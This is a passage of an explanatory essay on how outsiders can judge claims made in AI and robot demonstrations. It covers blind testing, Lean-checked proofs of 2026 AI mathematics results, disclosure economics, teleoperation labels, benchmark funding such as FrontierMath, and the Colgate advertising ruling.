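A reader can understand those two figures without knowing anything about horses. Pfungst, who published his results in 1907, also found the cause. Without realizing it, questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw their heads move. He couldn't add, but people who dismissed the demonstration as a fraud were also wrong, since he could read movements that a commission of experts had missed.

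In a blind test, the people who could influence the result do not know the answer beforehand. A user who knows the answers may ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" only when it gets one wrong. This hints to the chatbot when to change its answer, yet the user may honestly report that it solved the problem. A questioner who doesn't know the answers can't give this hint.

### Answers that nobody has published

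Even when the questioner is blinded, a system may do well because its training data contained the answers. Since 1994, the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, have dealt with this by choosing proteins whose shapes are not yet public because laboratories have only just worked them out, or soon will. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and finding its shape in the laboratory can take years. The organisers give competitors only the order of the amino acids. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results, without knowing which team made which prediction.

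The main score is

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within $d$ ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A perfect prediction scores 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4.

Andrei Lupas's laboratory in Germany had tried for about ten years to work out the structure of one protein in that round. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. AlphaFold's prediction let his team make sense of its measurements in half an hour.

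### Rules that the claimant did not write

The 2005 desert race for robot vehicles was informative partly because DARPA chose the course. It gave the teams the 132-mile route only two hours before the start and banned them from steering the vehicles during the race. All but one of the 23 finalists got further than the best vehicle of 2004. Tesla's engineers, by contrast, had mapped the route in advance for their 2016 film. DARPA's rules did allow some human help before the start, and people on Carnegie Mellon's team used the two hours to refine the route with maps and images. "Driverless" therefore meant without human help after the start. Anyone relying on such a result should also read the rules.

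The magician James Randi's foundation offered $1 million to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal power. The foundation and the applicant first had to agree in writing on what would count as success or failure, and the result had to be obvious enough that no judge was needed. More than 1,000 people applied before the offer ended in 2015, and none passed even the preliminary test.

An earlier case shows why the written agreement mattered. On American television in 1981, James Hydrick said he could turn the pages of a telephone book with his mind. Randi scattered bits of plastic foam around the book so that they would move if Hydrick blew on the pages. No page turned, and Hydrick blamed static electricity from the foam. A claimant who has accepted the foam in writing can't easily use that excuse. Randi had an interest in never paying, so a claimant could reasonably refuse conditions that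 seemed unfair, but refusing every condition that anyone proposes is more suspicious.

### Marking by an outside body

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems and marks their proofs out of 42. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google announced that an AI model had scored 35, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own markers had graded Google's answers. OpenAI, which announced its score two days before Google, had recruited three former medallists to grade its answers.

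OpenAI published its proofs, so mathematicians could mark them themselves. Everyone else could rely on the organisers' confirmation of Google's score but, at first, had only OpenAI's own claim about its score. A careful news report would therefore have described the two results differently, though the initial lack of outside confirmation was no reason to think OpenAI's score was wrong.

The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score but said that the organisers could not check the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used or whether people had helped. Outside markers can confirm that the answers were right without knowing whether the system produced them unaided.

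### Release for public use

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and put predictions for about 350,000 proteins online. Biologists could then try it on proteins that no demonstrator would have picked. They found it much less useful for proteins without a fixed shape, and for working out what a single mutation does. Public release is the best way to learn how a system does on other tasks and in ordinary use, but the results come out slowly, in many separate reports.

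Companies often announce their most striking results before outsiders can use the system. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. According to Quanta Magazine, the company used 10,000 AI agents running on a model unavailable to the public. Outsiders could check the proof but could not give the model another problem.

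### What a proof checker checks

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean. A person or an AI model writes a file containing definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small core program then tests whether each step follows from the definitions and the accepted rules of logic. If a step is missing, the proof fails or Lean flags the gap. The author's fame or persuasiveness doesn't affect the result, and anyone with a computer and the file can repeat the check.

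Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file matches the author's English description. The two can differ because of Lean's conventions. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$, and its standard library defines a number divided by zero as zero. Someone who forgot this could prove a statement that is true in Lean but doesn't mean what they intended. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) therefore treats checking the proof and interpreting its statement as separate jobs.

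The second job, checking the translation, is usually much smaller. OpenAI released ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026 with a list of the formal statements to read. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader had to examine 12 statements instead of 249 pages. That still takes an expert, but far more experts can check the statements than the full 249 pages.

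### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on a set of on-off switches, each involving up to three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies the whole list. With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed number $c > 0$, every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$. Researchers then used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

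Models at OpenAI and Anthropic both found faster algorithms on 16 October, and the companies announced them ten days later. Apart from a much smaller factor, the running time in both papers is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The hypothesis fails because $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed $c$. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, it is 1 for about 65,000 switches and does not fall to one half until $2^{256}$ switches, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros.

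The result is therefore a major advance in theory that gives no reason to expect faster software. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the algorithm does nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It also does not settle whether P equals NP, the most famous question in the field. What the models proved does not justify worrying about a bank's encryption, as someone might after reading that AI had toppled a pillar of computer science.

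Both companies published Lean proofs. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had also posted proofs that give up some speed for a simpler argument. Fortnow had not checked OpenAI's proof when he wrote, on 28 October, that it was "safe to assume" that the hypothesis was "toast". Even a specialist like him could reach a conclusion from the surrounding evidence before working through the details. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that uses only elementary methods. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were theirs but they had used ChatGPT extensively.

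Two laboratories reached the same answer, possibly because their models had learned from the same papers. That possibility matters less here than it would for two opinions, because Lean checks each proof regardless of where the idea came from. The simpler proofs don't depend on anyone having translated the hypothesis correctly into Lean, because they are written in ordinary mathematical language about 3-SAT itself.

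### What the certificate leaves open

#### Whether the formal statement matches

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, with $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$. The proof still refutes the hypothesis, since the exponent divided by $n$ shrinks to zero, but Lean did not check the exact speed that OpenAI announced.

Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the proof was "reviewed by other instances of the same models". Copies of one model may well share a misunderstanding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a separate reader's would be. But Anthropic also kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it.

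People outside the companies soon did. Totó Busnello read both formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Carlos Toledo noticed that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers also gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. On 6 November he reported machine checks that connected the two, with a few bridging steps still in prose. He built the checks with Claude and acknowledged that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

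OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to organise an examination of its proof, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. Few people are better qualified than those two to compare a formal statement with it. The three took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. They warned that their involvement was not a certification, so an outsider should not count their names as further endorsements.

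#### How much people helped

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the model found the core algorithm with "no human input" and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", according to a report in *Science* that Novaknown quotes, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

Lean would have accepted the same files if a person had dictated every line, so the certificate doesn't support Anthropic's statement. The statement may well be true, but the support for it is the company's word. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false, but it matters a lot to someone deciding whether AI can do research alone.

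#### What it cost and how many problems were tried

Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens, or fragments of text, to find the algorithm. OpenAI said each of the ten results it released in the summer cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

OpenAI was more open on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. If each group solved one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt used as much,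 including the failures would raise the figure per success nearly 11-fold, to about 32 hours.

A model's failures on other problems do not weaken a checked proof, and many of those problems were probably too hard for any mathematician too. The number of problems tried matters only for the broader claim that a model can solve any open problem it is given.

A reader also has to check which results have certificates. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, points out that only some of the 372 results have them, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

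#### Whose ideas the model used

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof passed Lean's checks while people were arguing about its origin. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge had been using a particular method on a related problem. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the wider worry is whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

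Only records of who knew what, and when, could settle this, as in Mestre's dispute with Anthropic. Even an entirely correct proof would not show that OpenAI had behaved well, and Buckmaster could still be entirely right.

### What the mathematicians objected to

Mathematicians issued several public statements about AI in 2026. Most of their complaints were not about errors in the proofs, though a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have assumed they were.

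The Leiden Declaration, released around the start of June, came closest to questioning correctness. About 60 researchers and policymakers had met in the Netherlands the previous autumn, and participants spent months agreeing on the text. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, reports that they worried about subtle errors in AI proofs, companies' secrecy, and AI models that repeat people's ideas without credit. They asked researchers to disclose their use of AI and to have every paper peer-reviewed. They proposed these rules for the whole field and did not judge any particular proof.

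On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration on AI and mathematics. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* describes their argument that mathematics exists to advance people's understanding as well as to solve problems, and that the "mass production" of AI proofs endangers that first purpose. The signatories saw a "severe misalignment" between the companies' goals and those of mathematics. Their complaint assumes that AI can produce proofs in large numbers, so it isn't evidence that AI can't do mathematics.

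The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians had launched the same week, was angrier. Within a day of OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of disregarding the norms of research and rejected its assertion that the release advanced mathematics. The association's use of "purporting" to describe the manuscripts suggests some doubt about the solutions, but it did not identify any mathematical error. It mentioned lawsuits accusing OpenAI of plagiarism, but did not allege that any of the manuscripts had copied anyone's work. On its website, AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

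Aaronson, a computer scientist, rejected the idea that companies should leave open problems alone, because anyone has always been free to try to solve them. But he also wanted human understanding to stay central to mathematics, and the experience of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had shown him why it was at risk. She had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model had now proved with a Lean certificate. She told him that the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", and that nobody could follow it without help from AI.

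OpenAI gave a partial reply on 26 October. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said that OpenAI was changing how it released them in response to feedback. It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the new results. OpenAI largely accepted that a correct proof is not enough, but not that it should stop announcing discoveries, since it announced three more on the same page.

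Some mathematicians had already started trying to understand the October results. One was that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have disrupted the expected pattern of the prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a race to simplify that proof. Ben Green of Oxford worked out a more elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened it to three pages.

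## What demonstrators should disclose, and what silence means

Few demonstrations come with anything as easy to check as a Lean file. A company that films a robot folding shirts knows whether someone was steering it and how many shirts it dropped, and could put both facts in a caption. Outsiders may search for hours and never find them. That is a practical reason to ask demonstrators to disclose such facts, and philosophers have given others.

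### Why outsiders need more help

Critics of Anderson's criteria reply that applying them takes much more than the high-school education and web access she considers enough. For example, she recommends using surveys, literature reviews and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to find out whether experts agree. A layperson would need to know which journals matter in the field and how many papers amount to a consensus, and schools rarely teach either.

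Ghanaians had to judge a dispute of this kind in 2015. The country's Food and Drugs Authority had approved trials of Ebola vaccines in the town of Hohoe, but the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, objected that one of the trials was unsafe. Both organisations had well-qualified people, and each spoke as an institution, so Ghanaians had no individual scientist to place on Anderson's scale of expertise. A rumour spread that the trials were meant to bring Ebola into the country, and parliament suspended the trials. It approved them five months later, but they had lost momentum and never took place.

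The critics want experts to publish their qualifications, track records and the state of opinion in the field along with their claims. Laypeople would then only have to verify this information, and science journalists could help them catch any false details from dishonest experts. A defender of Anderson could answer that this remedy relies on her own criteria. The Ghanaian public mostly lacked the information needed to apply them.

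The philosopher Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes fields where even that information might not help. On a "cognitive island", only an expert can recognise another expert. A field is an island if it has no test that outsiders can read and no link to a field that has one. Axe-throwing is not an island, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Particle physics is not one either, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Moral and artistic judgement may be islands. On an island, a complete beginner cannot pick out a good adviser, and even a conscientious person with poor judgement will tend to choose advisers who make it worse.

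But Nguyen also argues that people with some skill can recognise someone more skilled, such as a colleague whose arguments keep improving on theirs. And few AI demonstrations are on Nguyen's islands. Anyone can see whether a shirt has been folded, but the company has not shown all the results.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) proposes that we stop looking for criteria that tell laypeople which expert to trust. He argues that people can apply the existing criteria only by relying on someone they already trust. For example, whether they are impressed by a major university's degrees or a dissident institute's prizes depends on which institution they trust. To judge whether experts have agreed too readily, a layperson would have to know when a biologist or a linguist ought to defer to colleagues, which takes expertise in the field. Levy considers laypeople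 who attempt such judgments at least as unreliable as experts who pronounce on subjects outside their own.

Levy also doubts that track records help much. He argues that if a record were easy to read, it would usually have settled the dispute already, so the disputes that last are the ones where records don't help. This is convincing for climate change, where people have worked for years to obscure the evidence, but less so for an AI product that a company announced last week. Levy accepts that anyone can tell when ChatGPT is working and when it is producing nonsense. Nobody needed expertise to see that no Tesla had driven itself across the country by the end of 2017, either. But even a careful viewer can't know how many shirts a robot dropped off camera.

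Levy would focus on making signs of trustworthiness more reliable. When people began trading with strangers, personal reputation no longer guaranteed quality, so societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and laws. He thinks expert claims need something similar. A standard set of disclosures for demonstrations would be a small step in that direction. Outsiders would still have to trust someone to notice false disclosures, but it is easier to catch a company in a definite false statement than in a misleading impression.

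### When silence is bad news

Economists have a theory of what it means when a seller leaves something out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Milgrom opens his 2008 survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, by asking readers to imagine investing in a company that shows them an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology.

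Suppose five companies each sell a shirt-folding robot, and the robots succeed on 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of attempts respectively. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. It cannot lie, but it can keep quiet. Buyers know all this, but not which company has which robot, so they value a silent company's robot at the average for all the silent companies.

| Success rates of the silent companies | What buyers assume about each | Who gains most by speaking |
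|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50% | The company at 90 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40% | The company at 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30% | The company at 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20% | The company at 30 |
| 10 | 10% | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. The other companies disclose their figures voluntarily, and buyers can then work out even the silent company's figure.

The argument assumes that disclosure is free and verifiable, that buyers know the companies have the figures, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If buyers cannot verify the figures, the argument fails immediately, because the company at 10 per cent can announce 90. The argument weakens more gradually when the other assumptions fail.

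Suppose that success rates range evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and that disclosure costs a company as much as losing $c$ percentage points would, perhaps because rivals learn something from it. Companies below some threshold $t$ stay silent, and buyers value their robots at the average, $t/2$. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad t = 2c$$

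If disclosure costs 5 points, only companies whose robots work less than 10 per cent of the time stay silent. If it costs 20 points, every company below 40 per cent stays silent. Their robots work 20 per cent of the time on average, so silence is still a bad sign but no longer implies the worst possible result.

It is also harder to interpret if the company may not have the figure. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that unravelling breaks down when an audience is unsure what the speaker knows. If disclosure is free again but a fraction $u$ of companies never counted their failures, the threshold, written as a fraction, is

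$$t = \frac{\sqrt{u}}{1 + \sqrt{u}}$$

When a quarter of companies have not counted their successes, $t$ is one third, so a company that has counted and found a lower success rate can stay silent and pass for one that has not. This rewards companies for not counting, or for being vague about whether they did. An outsider who gets no success rate should therefore ask whether the company measured one.

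*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested how people respond to silence in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence.

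Suppose buyers in the five-company example give silent companies the benefit of the doubt and always assume 40 per cent. The companies at 30 and 10 then have no reason to speak, and buyers overrate their robots by 20 points on average. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. Most people who watch robot films don't get it either, because nobody later tells them what the film left out. However, a two-player game omits journalists and rivals, who can point out a missing figure to everyone else.

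### Is someone steering an unlabelled robot?

Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that unless a company or research paper explicitly describes a robot as completely autonomous, viewers should take it "with a very big pinch of salt". A stricter rule would be to assume that a person is steering the robot until the company says otherwise. This rule is more reliable the more often companies with autonomous robots say that they are autonomous.

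Suppose that half of all robot films show autonomous robots and the rest show teleoperated ones, and that no company falsely claims autonomy. If companies label 90 per cent of the autonomous films, an unlabelled film has only a 9 per cent chance of showing an autonomous robot. If they label half, the chance is 33 per cent. If they label only 10 per cent, it is 47 per cent, so a missing label is almost no evidence of teleoperation.

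Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a short film with accompanying notes, counts such labels in a small sample. On 28 October its makers checked ten videos from six robot companies, looking for a statement in the video or on the company's own page.

| Company | Videos | Did it state that the robot was autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 3 | Yes |
| AGIBOT | 1 | In part |
| Boston Dynamics | 3 | No statement |
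| Unitree | 1 | No statement |
| UBTECH | 1 | No statement |
| 1X | 1 | Not checked, because the video had no captions |

Half of the videos gave no indication of whether a person was steering the robot, and none indicated when a person was steering. With only ten videos, six of them from Figure and Boston Dynamics, the sample is too small and uneven to give a rate for the industry. A label also records only what a company stated, which may differ from what the robot did.

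The count is more useful for judging videos from particular companies. Figure labelled all three of its videos, so an unlabelled one from Figure would be suspicious. Boston Dynamics labelled none of its three, so a missing label reveals little about any one of them. Unitree described a robot as "Fully Autonomous" in a September post on X, but used no such label in its October post launching the H2-X robot. That omission is more telling than Boston Dynamics's because Unitree had used a label before, but Token Runner could not confirm whether anyone was steering the H2-X.

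Labels on some scenes can make the others easier to interpret. 1X's launch film for its home robot NEO labeled two scenes as autonomous, one of the robot getting the door and one of it putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X confirmed in October 2025 that everything the film presented as AI was fully autonomous. A viewer who noticed the labels had good reason to suspect that a person was controlling the robot in the other scenes. When *The Wall Street Journal* tested NEO that month, a voice explained that an operator in another room was in control. But 1X also posted the film on X, where the post has had 69 million impressions. The post's text has no label, so anyone who scrolled past without watching missed the distinction.

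It is therefore reasonable to assume teleoperation when making a decision, but that assumption is poor grounds for an accusation. Someone thinking of buying a household robot should plan on needing an operator until the company states otherwise in writing. A journalist should report that the company did not say whether the robot was teleoperated. An unlabelled robot may be autonomous, or it may be repeating a routine that engineers programmed in advance, which requires neither an operator nor any decisions by the robot.

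### Six things to disclose

A standard list would make silence easier to notice, because everyone could see which line a company had left blank. The statements in this table are invented examples.

| Item | A useful statement | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human help | "An operator took over twice in 11 minutes, both times to free a sleeve." | Did the system do it unaided? |
| Playback speed and cuts | "Shown at four times normal speed, with no cuts or other edits." | Did it happen as shown? |
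| Attempts and failures | "We made 31 attempts and 19 succeeded. This is the 12th." | How often does it succeed? |
| Prior practice | "The robot had trained on these shirts, but not in this room." | On what other tasks? |
| Prompts and computing cost | "Full prompt attached. Best of 16 answers, at £40 for all 16." | Did the system do it unaided? Does it hold in ordinary use? |
| Funding and access to test material | "We paid for this test and had seen most of its questions." | On what other tasks? |

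A company can understate human help by choosing what counts as help. According to Bloomberg's sources, the robots at Tesla's party walked under their own control, so Tesla could have advertised "autonomous walking" while people controlled much of the rest. 1X says on its website that NEO "works autonomously by default", and also that one of its experts can guide the robot through chores it doesn't know. Both statements may be true, but a buyer needs to know which chores NEO can do on its own and which require an expert. The disclosure should cover human help with each part of the task, including preparing the system's input and picking out its best results. Figure is strict about human help in its own tests, counting an attempt as a failure if a person has to step in for safety.

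Playback speed matters because robots are usually slow, partly for safety. Ars Technica reports that companies sometimes disclose speeding up a film to two or four times normal speed. If a robot seems to keep pace with a person in a film at four times normal speed, it actually takes four times as long as the person. A company can hide the speed-up in small print, or disguise a cut as a change of camera angle. It can also disclose a minor edit and leave viewers to assume that there were no larger ones, as happened with Google's note on its Gemini film. Posting the uncut recording beside the edited one would take little effort and address most of these problems.

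Counting attempts guards against showing only the best one, but only if the company decides beforehand what counts as an attempt and as a success. Otherwise it can call early failures rehearsals, or stop counting after a lucky run. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robot succeeded on 56 per cent of attempts in 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 9 per cent for a version that had not first learned from video of people. Figure could have made an impressive film with either version, since even the worse one had about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. These are Figure's own measurements, but they show that the better version still failed 44 per cent of the time, which a film of one success would have hidden.

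Demonstrators should state which parts of a demonstration were new to the system and which it had practised. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of a robotics company, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any setting is much harder for a robot than a single backflip on stage. The homes in Figure's test were new to the robot, but its training included data on the specific tasks, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle chores it had never practised. A company could also build a "new" kitchen with the same cups and cupboards as the old one. Letting a visitor bring a cup is a better check than any statement. This disclosure is harder to make honestly for AI models, because a developer may not know everything in its training data.

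Prompts, the instructions people give an AI model, matter because they can contain much of the thinking a task requires. Jo and Wilson also point out that results depend on the strategy a model uses while answering, and that some systems can use more computation for harder tasks. A developer might have a model answer each question 64 times and submit the most common answer. This may well raise the score, but it costs about 64 times as much, and an ordinary user will probably ask only once. A developer could mislead readers by publishing the final prompt without mentioning the weeks of trial and error behind it, or by giving the cost of the successful run alone. Developers could also report results for several wordings of each question, since Jo and Wilson say benchmarks usually use only one.

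Demonstrators cannot fully establish at launch that an ability holds in ordinary use, because ordinary use has not started. If they disclose a realistic cost per answer, readers can at least tell who could afford to try the system.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models of the time solved less than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 scored about 25 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch added to its paper that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

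Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. After an online post drew attention to this in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch explained that its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He acknowledged that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. The two organisations had agreed verbally that OpenAI would not train its models on this material.

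None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but access to the problems can raise a score even if a company never trains on them. The company can use them to compare versions of a model and announce the best-scoring one, much as some companies did on Chatbot Arena. Someone who read about the score in December could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had never seen the answers, and had no way to find out that this was wrong.

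In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The gap between this score and OpenAI's original one had innocent explanations too. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Readers could have chosen between these explanations more easily if OpenAI had published its settings and costs with the original score.

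A company that funds a test can mislead readers by disclosing the funding late, or by disclosing it without mentioning its access to the questions. That access matters more than the funding, because if a company pays for a test without seeing the questions, the main concern is whether the tester felt free to publish a bad result. The disclosure should state who has seen which questions and what they may do with them, and it should appear with the score, because few people go back to read a corrected paper.

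### Trade secrets, misuse and labels nobody reads

Most of the list would give little away to rivals, though companies will object that rivals can read disclosures too. A film's playback speed or the presence of an operator reveals almost nothing about how to build a robot. A failure rate does show rivals how far ahead a company is, and a prompt may be worth copying. The formula $t = 2c$ suggests that the more a disclosure would harm a company by helping its rivals, the less outsiders should conclude from its absence. They should therefore hold silence about an operator against a company much more than silence about a prompt. A company can also describe a secret without giving it away, for example by stating that its prompt ran to 3,000 words and included worked solutions.

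Some details could help criminals, so a company whose model has broken into a computer network should not publish the prompts or security flaws involved. It could still report how many networks the model tried and whether engineers helped. Publishing the cost might encourage attackers, but it is one of the figures policymakers most need when deciding how urgent the threat is. A company that withholds something for safety should say what it is withholding, or readers cannot tell whether it is being cautious or hiding something embarrassing. Even with that disclosure, outsiders will not always be able to tell whether safety is a pretext.

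The most serious objection to labels is that people do not read them. Google published its explanation of the Gemini film on the first day, and many viewers still misunderstood the film. Labels also get lost when people clip and share videos, as happened with the AI-generated films of running robots. A caption that stays on screen throughout would survive sharing better than a note in the description. A label can also work with few readers if one of them is a journalist or a rival who will tell others.

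Missing labels are a harder problem, because players in the experiment by Jin and colleagues were too trusting when information was missing. One remedy is a caption such as "attempts: not stated", which shows the omission to viewers who would not have noticed it. Companies have little reason to advertise their own omissions, so a video platform, an event organiser or a law would probably have to require such captions.

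## Legal rules on demonstrations and testing by third parties

A law requiring companies to state in captions what their demonstrations omit would be new. But US law has restricted some staged demonstrations since the 1960s, and the leading case involved shaving cream.

### Shaving sandpaper

Colgate-Palmolive wanted to show television viewers that its Rapid Shave cream could soften sandpaper. In three one-minute commercials, an announcer promised to prove it, someone spread the cream on what looked like sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved the surface clean. Chief Justice Warren (1965), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, described two deceptions: real sandpaper of that kind had to soak for about 80 minutes before a razor could shave it, and the surface in the film was plexiglass covered in sand. Colgate used plexiglass because real sandpaper would have looked like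 plain coloured paper on television.

By the time the case reached the US Supreme Court, Colgate no longer disputed the first deception. The remaining question was whether the plexiglass would have been deceptive even if the cream had worked exactly as shown. Colgate argued that buyers care whether a product works, not how the advertiser filmed it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had issued an order against hidden props, but an appeals court had largely agreed with Colgate and twice refused to enforce it.

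The Supreme Court sided with the FTC. It found that the commercials told viewers that a razor could shave sandpaper treated with the cream, that someone had confirmed this by experiment, and that they were watching the experiment for themselves. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the first two claims were true. The third was false, and it mattered because it offered viewers proof that did not depend on the company's word. The Court compared this to inventing a testimonial from a respected source. Even if the product is excellent and the seller tested it honestly, buyers are relying on an endorsement that does not exist.

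Most props remain legal. Actors in a commercial may eat mashed potato that looks like ice cream, because the advertiser isn't offering the potato as proof of anything. The potato becomes deceptive if the advertiser invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture for themselves. Colgate also objected that some products cannot be demonstrated honestly on television, and the Court replied that television was then the wrong medium for demonstrating them.

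In *Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, an appeals court applied the ruling to car window advertisements in which the producer had used an open window. The glass company said it had not known and blamed the producer, an independent contractor, but the court held the company responsible. An AI company would probably have similar trouble blaming the agency that edited its launch film.

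### What the rule would mean for an AI video

The three messages are useful for analysing a film of an AI system. In its Gemini film, Google told viewers that the model could reason about drawings, that Google had tried this, and that the viewers were watching it happen. The first two messages were true, but the third was false because the model had received still pictures and typed questions. Under the Colgate ruling, Google could not defend the film by showing that Gemini's answers were accurate.

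Google's best reply would be that the ruling concerns undisclosed props, and that Google published an explanation on the first day. A regulator would then have to decide whether an explanation that many viewers missed counts as disclosure. The shortened delays are more like the 80-minute soak, because they made the product look faster than it was.

The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own review body, opened an inquiry into whether the film accurately showed how Gemini responded to speech and video, and how quickly. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google agreed to remove the film from search results, and the division did not review the claims on their merits. The case therefore does not prove that Google deceived the public, or that it did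 not. People can still watch the film beside the blog post that explains it.

The inquiry ended in September 2024, nine months after the film came out, too late to help people who watched it at launch. The division had little experience to draw on because it opened its first inquiries involving AI that year, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025).

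The Colgate ruling also has gaps. The FTC's order covered demonstrations that help to sell a product, and Tesla was not selling Optimus when Elon Musk posted the shirt-folding film. It is also unclear whether the order would cover selective display, because viewers who see only a successful attempt are still seeing a real one. A regulator could argue that such a film implies the robot usually succeeds, but the Supreme Court did not consider that argument.

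### A truck rolling downhill

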